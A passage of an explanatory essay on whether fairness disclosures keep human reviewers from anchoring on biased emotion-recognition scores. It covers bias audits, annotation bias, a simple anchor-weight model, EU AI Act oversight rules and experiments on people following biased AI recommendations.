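# Do fairness disclosures stop people from anchoring on biased algorithmic scores? Evidence from emotion recognition and similar tools

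## Emotion scores, anchoring and what a fairness disclosure would have to do

Emotion recognition AI scores a face, a voice or a text for emotions such as anger or happiness. Employers use it on recorded job interviews, market researchers use it on consumers, and some companies have developed versions that scan crowds for possible threats. Often a person still sees the score and makes the final judgement. That person is a reviewer, or a labeller if the task is to rate or categorise an image.

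Psychologists have known since the 1970s that when people see a number before making an estimate, their estimate shifts towards that number. So if the software gives one demographic group higher anger scores than another group with the same expressions, reviewers who were even-handed to begin with may give skewed ratings.

One simple remedy is a fairness disclosure, which tells reviewers how a tool's scores or errors differ between demographic groups. (An error disclosure gives only the overall error rate.) Whether a fairness disclosure can work depends partly on facts about the tools and partly on arithmetic, which makes success harder than it looks.

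### What the tools output

A typical facial emotion recognition tool finds the face in an image, measures which facial muscles have moved, and converts the pattern into one number per emotion. The standard code for these movements is the Facial Action Coding System, by the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, which breaks expressions into numbered "action units". Unit 6 is raised cheeks, unit 12 is raised lip corners, and together they make the textbook happy face.

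The commercial product AFFDEX works this way. In *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, it analysed interviewees through their computer cameras and scored anger, sadness, disgust, joy, surprise, fear and contempt from 0 to 100. *Overconfident, but angry at least* describes FaceReader, from the Dutch company Noldus, which uses a neural network and returns a percentage for each of six emotions in every video frame. Amazon added fear as Rekognition's eighth emotion, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon detects fear with biometric facial analysis*. These numbers look alike but aren't the same quantity. A 40 for anger can mean a faintly angry face in one product and an uncertain classification in another, and a labeller who sees only the number can't tell which.

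Accuracy depends heavily on the test. FaceReader 6 averaged 88% in one validation study. AFFDEX's accuracy on valence (whether an expression is pleasant or unpleasant) was 73% for pictures of textbook expressions and 55% for moving faces on video. The review *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* describes the same drop across products, which do best on posed faces and on happiness, and worse on natural expressions of anger, fear and sadness. AIMultiple, an industry analyst site, tested twelve general-purpose AI models from 2026 that can process images on 70 labelled face photographs. The best model scored 67%, and the models together scored 22% on anger. The test was small, but most of the concern about race involves anger.

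A tool can also fail before it produces any score. *SynPAIN* (2025), which presents a set of computer-generated faces in pain and at rest, includes a check of FaceReader 9.1. The software failed to find a face more often for some ethnic groups than for others.

### Labels without a ground truth

The software learns what anger looks like from labelled pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) describes how the large public datasets were labelled. AffectNet contains about a million faces from the web. People labelled about 420,000 of them by hand, and a neural network trained on those labels, with an average accuracy of 65%, labelled most of the rest. For RAF-DB, also collected from the web, about 40 crowdworkers labelled each image. The "correct" answer in such a dataset is therefore what an annotator, or the largest share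 of about 40, would call the face.

An emotion score may differ a lot from what the person felt. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) compared a facial module's output with users' own reports while they talked to an AI agent. Disgust and anger made up 62.5% of what the module detected, while the users mostly reported happiness, calm or attention. When users said they were attentive, the module returned disgust in 62.5% of cases, probably because people look serious when they concentrate.

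The module was clearly wrong if it is meant to detect feelings, but perhaps not if it is meant to describe how a face would strike an onlooker. Ekman held that a few basic emotions show on the face in much the same way everywhere. The psychologist Alan Fridlund held that expressions are social signals that people send for a purpose and that need not match any inner state. EPIC, a US privacy group, took a position close to Fridlund's in comments on the EU's prohibition of some emotion recognition. It argued that people often display emotions they don't have and that reading feelings from outward signs is probably impossible.

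Many training images show people who weren't feeling the emotion in the picture. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) sampled 761 images from AffectNet and RAF-DB, which supposedly show faces "in the wild", and judged 46.5% of the AffectNet images and 35.3% of the RAF-DB images to be posed. These percentages are approximate because the criteria were rough (recognisable film actors, plain studio backgrounds, smiles without raised cheeks).

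Fairness testing can avoid some of this problem because it doesn't require knowing what anyone feels. Two people who move the same facial muscles by the same amount should get the same emotion label, even if they feel differently. A label that doesn't fit the expression is an inference inconsistency, and a difference in average scores between demographic groups whose expressions are alike is a group gap. Testing for either still requires a trustworthy measure of the expression itself.

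### Audits of the tools

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) is the audit that made the racial gap in emotion scores widely known. Rhue ran a public set of professional basketball players' photographs through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, and compared the scores of black and white players. Both services assigned more negative emotions to black players. Face++ scored them as angrier even after Rhue controlled for how much they smiled. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous, but only when the expression was ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as the smile widened.

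Rhue wrote in The Conversation that, on average, Face++ scored black faces as twice as angry as white faces, and Microsoft's service scored them as three times as contemptuous. In one pair of photographs, Face++ detected that both Darren Collison, who is black, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, were smiling, but gave Collison nearly as high a score for anger as for happiness. Microsoft's tool rated both men above 90% happy and gave only Collison a trace of contempt. The ratios should be read with care, because a contempt score can triple and still be tiny, and labellers respond to the difference in points.

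Rhue tested the 2018 versions of two products. Newer audits cover more faces and more groups, mostly with open research models. Khan and Stinson applied two such models to FairFace, a collection with balanced race labels, and looked at the faces the models labeled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. Of the white faces given these labels, 23.4% were smiling, compared with 33% of Black faces, 35.6% of East Asian faces and 37.7% of Southeast Asian faces. Neutral faces followed the same pattern, at 32.7% for white people and 51.2% for Black people. These results are consistent with Rhue's, but the comparison assumes that all groups smiled equally often in the original photographs. If Southeast Asian people smiled more in the FairFace photographs, an unbiased model would produce some of the same difference.

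The most recent audit, from October 2026, found no gap between Black and white faces at all. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five open models on photographs of children. On the one dataset where they compared races, the models labelled 60% of the Black children's expressions correctly and 61% of the white children's. South Asian children came out lower, at 53%, but there were only ten of them, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory. An open mouth mattered far more than race: accuracy was 46% with the mouth open and 69% with it closed, largely because the models took a dropped jaw for surprise. (Part of that difference came from the mix of emotions in the two sets. With the mix held equal it was 10 to 21 points, depending on the model.)

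This doesn't overturn Rhue's result, because Hallmen and colleagues measured accuracy, while Rhue measured average scores. Suppose a model mislabels 40% of the faces in each of two groups, but mislabels them as angry in one group and as surprised in the other. Its accuracy is the same for both groups, but its anger scores are badly skewed. Anyone worried about labellers absorbing a bias therefore needs to know the direction of the errors.

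The same limit applies to *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions*, which found no significant difference in accuracy by race or sex when GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were tested on 672 expressions from 43 actors. Developers have since replaced all three models, and 43 actors is a small sample for detecting a modest gap.

Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, did look at direction, with a different task. They gave four open multimodal models a short description of an event and asked what emotion a particular person would feel. The person was identified by a phrase such as "a Black male", by a photograph with a neutral expression, or by both. With the phrase alone, the models answered "anger" about 34,300 times for Black people and 24,600 times for Asian people. With the photograph alone,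 the differences shrank, even though the models could name the person's race 77% of the time, but they remained statistically significant. The models' answers therefore reflect a stereotype about who gets angry, and words trigger it more strongly than faces do. The task didn't test whether models misread expressions, but the results suggest that a system which gives the model a written profile along with the picture will produce more skew than one which gives it only the picture.

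None of these newer audits repeats Rhue's measurement on a current commercial product. There is good evidence of a racial gap in anger scores for the tools of 2018, and a gap is plausible for some models today, but buyers would have to measure its size in any given product.

### The people who label faces have biases too

Human judgments of emotion can also be biased, so they are not a fair baseline. Chen and Joo tested for gender bias in the annotations of facial-expression datasets. They call annotations unbiased if men and women with the same relevant action units are equally likely to be labelled "happy". They measured the action units with the program OpenFace, after checking against expert coding that it was equally accurate for both sexes. In the hand-labelled part of AffectNet, among faces with both raised cheeks and raised lip corners, annotators had labelled 86% of the women and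 78% of the men happy. In RAF-DB the figures were 91% and 81%. For anger, men were more likely to get the label. Two sets of laboratory photographs showed no significant difference. Chen and Joo credit expert vetting for that, but those sets are also much smaller, so a modest bias could have gone unnoticed.

Models learn bias from their training labels. Chen and Joo trained a classifier on one of the web datasets and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36% of the men and 36% of the women were happy. It labelled 39% of the women and 33% of the men as happy. When they evened out the labels before training, the gap fell to about half a percentage point.

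They found no evidence of systematic label bias by race, but their data could hardly have shown it, since white faces dominate the datasets. Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023), in *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, estimate that AffectNet's training images are 67% European-American, 7% African-American and under 2% South Asian. They also tested whether moving the training data towards racial balance would help. It improved both accuracy and fairness on a small set of posed children's faces, but neither on larger samples from AffectNet. One explanation they offer is that annotators are worse at judging expressions on faces of other races, a problem that adding more faces would not correct.

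*Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) reports that in a huge public collection of web images, men are over-represented among the angry faces and women among the happy ones, with subtler effects for race. But software assigned those emotions, so some of the pattern may reflect the bias that Chen and Joo describe rather than the images themselves.

### Anchoring and automation bias

The classic account of anchoring is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People estimate a quantity by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little. In the best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy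 did not reduce the effect.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The term comes from research on cockpit automation in the 1990s, and it covers both following a wrong recommendation and missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. A labeller with automation bias may never form an opinion of the face, while a labeller who anchors forms one that is too close to the score.

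Automation bias depends on trust, so evidence that a tool is unfair should weaken it. Anchoring can happen without trust, as it did in the wheel experiment, where participants had no reason to think the wheel's number was related to the United Nations. If emotion scores affect people in the same way, a labeller could fully believe a disclosure and still give a rating closer to the score.

Moving towards a score can also be reasonable, because the score may be right. A labeller who is unsure about a blurry photograph should give some weight to a tool that is usually accurate. All three causes look the same in a set of ratings, and the model below combines them.

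### The anchor weight

Let j be the rating a person would give alone, s the tool's score, and h the rating the person gives after seeing the score. Then

h = (1 − w)j + w·s

where w is the anchor weight, the share of the distance from j to s that the person moves. At w = 0 the score has no effect, and at w = 1 the person copies it. Someone who would have rated a face 30 for anger, sees a score of 60 and answers 42 has moved 12 points out of 30, so w is 0.4. Researchers can get w by collecting a first rating before they show the score, or by showing different scores to comparable people. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel fits the second design: a difference of 55 points between the anchors produced a difference of 20 between the medians, which is a weight of about 0.36. The straight line is a simplification (people may well ignore a score that looks absurd), but it is good enough to show what a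 disclosure has to achieve.

Average the formula over the faces in each of two groups and subtract. If w is the same for both groups,

gap in final ratings = (1 − w) × human gap + w × tool's gap

In an invented example, labellers working alone rate groups A and B both at 30 for anger, so the human gap is zero. The tool scores A at 40 and B at 30, although the expressions are alike. If the labellers give the tool's scores a weight of w = 0.4, their final ratings are 34 for A and 30 for B, a 4-point gap from people with no bias of their own.

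Suppose a disclosure lowers labellers' confidence in the tool and halves w to 0.2. The gap falls to 2 points. Halve w again and 1 point is left. This is uniform discounting, which means relying less on the tool for everyone alike. It removes the gap only when w reaches zero, and then there is no reason to show the score. It also reduces any help the scores were giving labellers with difficult faces, including those in group B, whose scores had nothing wrong with them.

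Selective anchoring means relying on the scores where they are fair and discounting them where they are not. If labellers keep w at 0.4 for group B and drop it to zero for group A, both groups end at 30, which closes the gap. They could do better by subtracting 10 points from every group A score before using it, which also closes the gap but keeps any other useful information in the score.

A disclosure such as "This tool is biased against group A" gives neither the emotion nor the number of points. Even the exact figure is easy to misuse. A labeller who hears that the tool overstates group A's anger by 10 points may form a rating of 34 under the score's influence and then subtract 10. The result is 24 against 30, a 6-point gap in the other direction. The labeller should have subtracted 4, but would need to know their own anchor weight to work that out. The error also isn't always constant.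 A flat deduction might suit the pattern Rhue found in Face++, where the anger gap persisted across degrees of smiling. Applied to Microsoft's contempt scores, it would over-correct broad smiles and under-correct ambiguous faces, where labellers presumably rely on the score most.

Everything so far assumed that the labellers were fair. Suppose instead that labellers working alone rate group A 10 points angrier than group B for the same expressions, and that the tool's gap is only 2 points. With w = 0.4, the final gap is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points, so anchoring has narrowed it. If a truthful disclosure that the tool is biased against group A halves w, the gap rises to 8.4 points.

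When the tool's gap and the human gap run in the same direction, giving the score more weight generally widens the final gap if the tool's gap is larger and narrows it if the tool's gap is smaller. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel. The narrowing case is plausible. Chen and Joo's annotators differed by 8 to 10 points in how often they applied the "happy" label to men and women with the same two action units, while their classifier with corrected labels differed by about half a point on its own test set. A labeller who learns only the tool's gap cannot tell which case applies, because that also requires ratings from people who never saw the score.

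## Three views of what protects people from a biased score

A reviewer who learns that a tool overstates one group's anger still has to work out the right rating. Lawmakers, researchers and companies disagree about how much to expect of reviewers. Some would inform them properly and trust them with the decision. Others think the score will still influence informed reviewers, and worry that human review makes a bad tool look safe. A third group would change the score or when reviewers see it, and would drop the tool for some uses. These views overlap. The EU's AI Act, for example, contains both detailed rules for informed human review and a ban on some uses of emotion recognition.

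### Informing the reviewer

The argument for disclosure is that nobody can see bias in a single score, because bias is a pattern across many faces. A labeller who sees an anger score of 60 can't know that the tool adds ten points for faces of the person's group unless someone who has tested it tells them. Without that information, they have no particular reason to doubt the score. The labeller can also notice things the software misses, such as that a stern-looking person is concentrating, and disclosure lets them combine the statistics with that context.

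The best-known format is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. It describes what the model is for and how well it performs, with results for separate groups and for combinations such as age and sex. One example in the paper was a card for a smile detector. When the detector reported a smile, it was wrong about older men much more often than about anyone else. The card therefore shows users the direction of the error, which an overall accuracy figure would not show.

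A card like this may help most before a reviewer sees any scores, because a buyer can still reject the tool. The AI Act relies partly on the same idea. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, better information should help organisations choose the right system as well as use it properly.

The EU AI Act requires disclosure for "high-risk" systems, which include emotion recognition wherever the Act doesn't ban it. The transparency rule, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires the companies that develop a system (providers) to give the organisations that use it (deployers) instructions covering its accuracy, its known risks to fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups.

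The European Commission's *Article 14*, the oversight rule, requires that reviewers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to pick reviewers with the competence, training and authority for the job. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions.

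The Act also requires providers to look for bias and correct it, so the reviewer is not the only safeguard. Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied.

Still, a provider could comply while telling reviewers very little. It could argue that the phrase "when appropriate" excuses it from giving group figures. The figures go to the deployer, and Article 13 doesn't require the deployer to show them to reviewers, although Article 14's requirement that reviewers understand the system's limits may have the same effect. "Performance" might also mean only accuracy, not the direction of the errors. Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is also weaker than requiring them to resist it.

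For emotion recognition, these duties don't yet apply. The EU had set them for August 2026, then postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. As of late 2026 the dates are:

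| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is being used on them | 2 August 2026 |
| Instructions for use, human oversight and deployers' duties for other emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

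The amending law also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure "AI literacy" and now must support its development. The law also extended to deployers a permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could make disclosures much more useful, because deployers can measure the gap between groups on their own cases instead of relying on the provider's test set.

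### Doubting the human check

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the fullest argument against relying on reviewers. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents and sorted them by what they require of the human reviewer. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule that an agency can satisfy by having someone click "approve". Fourteen emphasize the reviewer's discretion to depart from the tool's output. Seven, including the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement, which in practice means that the reviewer can overrule the tool, understands it and considers other information.

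Green concludes from research up to 2021 that people can't reliably do any of this. Part of the argument doesn't depend on experiments. Agencies usually adopt a tool because they believe it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Checking a prediction without knowing how the tool reached it can be harder than making one.

That point is weaker for emotion recognition than for tasks such as predicting crime. The labeller can see the face, and the software is often poor at recognising natural expressions of anger, so the labeller isn't clearly worse than the software at this task. But seeing the face doesn't show the labeller how the software's scores differ between groups.

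Green's main example, *State v. Loomis*, involved something close to a fairness disclosure. The case concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it in sentencing, provided a list of cautions came with the score. One caution was that some studies had raised the question of whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.

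Green objects that this left judges with contradictory guidance. The court praised risk scores as a source of reliable predictions but warned that they might be biased. It also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it may never change one, there is no reason to show it to a judge. A judge could still treat a doubtful score with caution, as judges do with doubtful witnesses, but the court gave no figure for the bias, so a judge who wanted to correct for it had no way of knowing by how much.

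Green also worries about who gets blamed when a tool fails. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system returned an incorrect match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigating officers, yet the chief and the vendors had put the system into use, and by the chief's own estimate it was wrong 96% of the time. A human check can therefore protect the people who chose the tool more than the people it judges. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

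Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, are also concerned about the reviewers. In an experiment they had run, people screening job applicants largely followed racially biased recommendations. They see this as a threat to autonomy because the tool changed people's choices without their knowledge. If they are right, asking reviewers whether a score swayed them won't reliably show whether it did. Laws that punish only intentional discrimination, such as one Texas passed in 2025, won't solve the problem either, because a manager who unknowingly adopts a tool's bias doesn't intend to discriminate. They want laws that also cover unintended harm, more funding to assess AI's effects, and incentives for responsible development.

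"Autonomy" may be the wrong word for some of these cases. A reviewer who follows a recommendation because they assume somebody has tested the tool is making a choice, though a badly informed one. If reviewers usually do this, that is an argument for disclosure.

Neither work proposes to take people out of the decision. Green would put the burden of proof on agencies. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to publish evidence that the tool suits the decision and that people can oversee it, including experiments on lay people and then on practitioners. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green would give a tool a smaller role if it is less trustworthy or if the decision calls for more individual judgement. Emotion scores in a job interview would probably do badly on both criteria. Routine labelling of photographs needs less discretion, so Green would allow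 even a weak tool there, but only to the extent that rigorous research showed it helped.

### Changing the score or withdrawing it

Green is more hopeful about a design in which reviewers commit to a preliminary judgement before they see the machine's. Like several other proposals, it assumes that changing the interface is easier than changing the people who use it.

In the anchoring formula from the previous section, a disclosure leaves the score s unchanged and relies on the reviewer to adjust the anchor weight w. If the developer corrects the scores before anyone sees them, s no longer contains the gap, so reviewers don't absorb it even if they anchor as strongly as before. Hiding the score for kinds of faces on which the tool has tested badly sets w to zero for those faces and leaves it unchanged for others. Asking for a first rating before showing the score records j, so a supervisor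 can see how far each reviewer moved and for whom.

To correct a score by group, the software must know or guess which group a person belongs to, and an average correction will be wrong for many individual faces. Someone also has to measure the gap between groups before correcting it, so the developer needs at least as much information as a good disclosure would contain. A first rating takes time, and it may be biased too.

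Some critics of emotion recognition think these protections improve a product that shouldn't exist. EPIC argues that people's outward signs don't reveal their feelings. If so, a score doesn't measure feeling even when it shows no gap between groups. Green similarly argues that even a reviewer who caught every error couldn't fix a use that is unjust in itself, and might make that use harder to oppose.

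The AI Act's ban reflects this view. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, it prohibits AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields describes the main aim as protection against discriminatory and intrusive outcomes, given the imbalance of power at work and in education. A job applicant, for example, can't easily refuse to be on camera. This imbalance would still be a reason for the ban even if the software were accurate and reviewers never anchored on its scores.

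The Commission's guidelines on what the ban covers are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. They apply the ban to recruitment and probation as well as ordinary employment, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and typing patterns, but not software that only analyses what someone has written. It also doesn't cover a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions, because it protects workers and not customers, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system that warns a tired pilot can be allowed.

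An employer in the EU therefore can't score the emotions of job applicants on video, but a market researcher can still score consumers. The ban depends on whose emotions the software reads, so it presumably doesn't cover a labeller who sees emotion scores while rating strangers' photographs, even though the labeller is at work.

Some respondents to a 2025 consultation wanted the ban extended to sensitive settings such as migration. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) found no immediate need, citing a lack of empirical evidence that the high-risk rules are insufficient there, but flagged the area for further consideration. This reason is weak because the high-risk rules had not begun to apply, so there could be no evidence of how well they work, and their postponement means there can be none before December 2027. There is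 little experience of the existing ban either. A year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions. The Commission's report gives August 2026 as the start of the enforcement rules.

A company can also withdraw its own tool. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service, one of the two that Rhue had tested, would stop inferring emotions. It closed the feature to new customers at once and to existing customers a year later. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of generalising from facial expressions across regions and demographic groups, and privacy. Microsoft kept the technology for some accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings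 to blind people. Customers who wanted emotion scores could still buy them from other companies.

Withdrawal also leaves people to judge faces unaided, which can widen the final gap if their own bias is worse than the tool's.

### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about values. For example, no experiment can show whether an employer is entitled to read an applicant's face for anger. The rest depends largely on four factual questions.

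Biased scores may move people's judgements less when people have other evidence to rely on. Tversky and Kahneman's participants knew very little about African membership of the United Nations, whereas a labeller can see the face. If the anchor weight is close to zero for labellers, none of these remedies matters much, and the labellers' own biases deserve more attention than the tool's.

The case for the informed reviewer holds only if disclosure produces selective anchoring, not just uniform discounting. Researchers can't distinguish the two from average reliance on the tool alone, so they have to break down the results by group.

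A fair test of whether design changes work better than disclosure would compare the two on the same task and include another group of reviewers who never see a score. It would also measure any loss of accuracy and any extra time the design changes cause, because hiding every score removes the tool's influence but may still produce worse ratings.

Finally, it is unclear whether laboratory results hold in real work. Most experiments last minutes and use paid volunteers with nothing at stake. Recruiters and judges have training and may have to defend their decisions, but they also have many cases to get through and see the same tool every day. Long use could teach them where the tool goes wrong, or it could make them less likely to check its scores.

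## Do biased scores change what people decide?

In most experiments, biased scores change people's decisions, often among people who showed no bias when working alone. The experiments measure different things, however. Some count how often people follow a recommendation, such as a tick beside a job applicant's name. Some measure how far people's own ratings move towards a number, which is anchoring in the strict sense. Others test whether people learn the tool's bias and repeat its errors before they see its answer or after it is switched off.

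Learned bias is a particular problem for disclosure because a warning about the tool may come too late for a reviewer who has already learned to make the same errors without it.

### Following a recommendation

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports the hiring experiment underlying Wilson and Caliskan's worries about autonomy. The researchers recruited 528 people in the United States through an online panel. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. The résumés signalled race through names and affiliations, such as being treasurer of an Asian student union.

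ChatGPT wrote the candidates' work histories. Other volunteers rated them without knowing the candidates' race, and for each job the researchers used the four histories with the most similar ratings. The qualified candidates were therefore about equally good, and anyone who did not choose the unqualified candidate had to favour one racial group by two to one.

Everyone did the first round without AI. In the other three, a green tick or red cross beside each candidate showed an AI recommendation that the researchers had made up. The two recommended candidates were one white and one non-white in the neutral round, and both from the same group in the severely biased round. For the moderately biased round, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favored white candidates when ranking similar résumés, and used either that bias or an equally strong one toward non-white candidates.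 Some participants hired for well-paid, high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, and others for low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

The results below come from 1,526 rounds. The AI figures are the share of its recommendations that favoured white candidates, and the human figures are the estimated chance that a participant picked more white than non-white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
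|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without AI, people showed no clear racial preference; the 41% didn't differ significantly from the 54% in the neutral rounds. With moderate bias, their choices followed the AI's almost exactly. With severe bias, they favoured the AI's preferred group between 85% and 91% of the time. For high-status jobs, the rise from 49% to 90% covers about four-fifths of the distance to the AI's 100%. That is comparable to an anchor weight of 0.8, although people were choosing between candidates, not rating them on a scale.

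The design probably makes this figure higher than it would be in many real decisions. When four candidates are equally good, a tick may be the only reason to prefer one of them, and following it doesn't mean choosing a worse candidate. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so it looked competent. The experiment doesn't show how often people would reject a clearly better applicant because of a red cross. But real applicant pools contain many near-ties, so a bias that affects only those choices can still determine who gets an interview.

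In the severe rounds, the AI gave ticks to one race and crosses to the other, and people still went along with it most of the time. This suggests that people accept even obvious bias, although Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington's news office that they accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Participants may not have noticed the bias, though. The researchers had told them that the study was about efficiency and whether AI tools decide as people do, and each person saw only one severely biased round.

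Even people who called the AI's recommendations poor may have been swayed by them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these people were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they had been without AI. But only 8% of the 528 people, about 42, called the recommendations poor, and only about a quarter of those would have seen that combination of job and bias, so the estimate may rest on about ten people.

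Among the 15% who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched common stereotypes, such as white men for high-status jobs, changed choices by only 4% on average. Severe bias that went against these stereotypes changed them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist a bias more easily when it is familiar. If so, a disclosure would help most with biases that people don't expect, but this part of the analysis was exploratory and needs a separate test.

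Half the participants took an implicit association test before the hiring task, and half afterwards. In this test, people sort faces or names together with words such as "competent" and "unskilled" as fast as they can, and researchers interpret faster responses to some pairings as a sign of unconscious associations. Many employers use such tests in bias training. According to the University of Washington's press release, bias dropped 13% when people took the test first.

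The statistics support a weaker claim, that taking the test first may have made people's choices a little less stereotyped in general. People who did so had a roughly 13% higher preference for Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the main change was a similar fall in the preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was. The pattern also didn't differ significantly between the types of AI recommendation (p = 0.62), so the experiment doesn't show that the test made people any less likely to follow a biased AI.

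The participants were online volunteers in a single session, all the candidates were men, and the AI gave yes-or-no recommendations instead of scores. Outside hiring, according to Vicente and Matute, Adam and colleagues also found that people deciding how to respond to mental health emergencies made biased decisions with the algorithm but not without it.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) examined first impressions, which comes closer to labelling faces. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that seemed to fit. Other people had already rated how strongly each trait is associated with men or women, so the researchers could measure how stereotyped the choices were. After judging 24 faces, participants judged 24 new ones with recommendations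 that supposedly came from an AI.

Unlike the people choosing job candidates, these participants were biased from the start, and chose more "male" traits for men and more "female" traits for women. Stereotyped recommendations widened this gap, and recommendations that went against the stereotype eliminated and even reversed it. Both results fit the anchoring formula. The counter-stereotyped recommendations had less influence than the stereotyped ones, which suggests that people give more weight to recommendations that agree with what they already believe. If so, a tool that exaggerates black people's anger would most influence labellers who already share that bias.

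Nobody can say which traits are correct for a stranger's face, so participants had little reason to reject the advice. Emotion labelling has the same problem to a lesser degree. All the faces were of young white adults, so the study tested gender stereotypes but not racial ones.

### Moving towards a number

The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see COMPAS risk scores along with a written caution, but did not indicate that anyone had tested the caution's effect. Two later online experiments tested the effect of the score, and the first also tested the effect of the caution. Their results seem at first to contradict each other.

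In the first experiment, 225 American crowdworkers read profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida, which listed their age, sex, race, charge and criminal record. For each defendant, they rated the risk of reoffending and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles, a second also saw the real COMPAS score, and a third saw the profiles and the score with a caution about race worded like the court's. The groups' predictions were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time. These differences weren't statistically significant, even though COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time.

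In the second experiment, the researchers used the same defendants but lowered each COMPAS score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, keeping scores between 0 and 10. The average rating was 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. Since the two versions of a score were at most six points apart, this 2.08-point difference implies an anchor weight of at least 0.35. The researchers calculated an average weight of 0.57 across the defendants.

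Two differences between the experiments can explain this. One is the outcome they measured. The first experiment reported accuracy, which can stay the same even when a score changes many ratings. The score may correct about as many predictions as it spoils, or it may change ratings without changing the yes-or-no predictions. For example, someone who would have rated a defendant 3 out of 10, and who answers 4 after seeing a score of 6, has anchored on the score but may still predict that the defendant won't reoffend.

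The experiments also made different comparisons. The first compared real scores with no scores. If a person's own rating was already close to the real score, seeing that score could shift it only a little, however strong the anchoring. The second experiment raised the same score for some participants and lowered it for others. This widened the gap between the scores and people's own ratings, making it a much better test of anchoring. But nobody in the second experiment rated the defendants without a score, so we can't tell whether the low scores or the high ones influenced ratings more.

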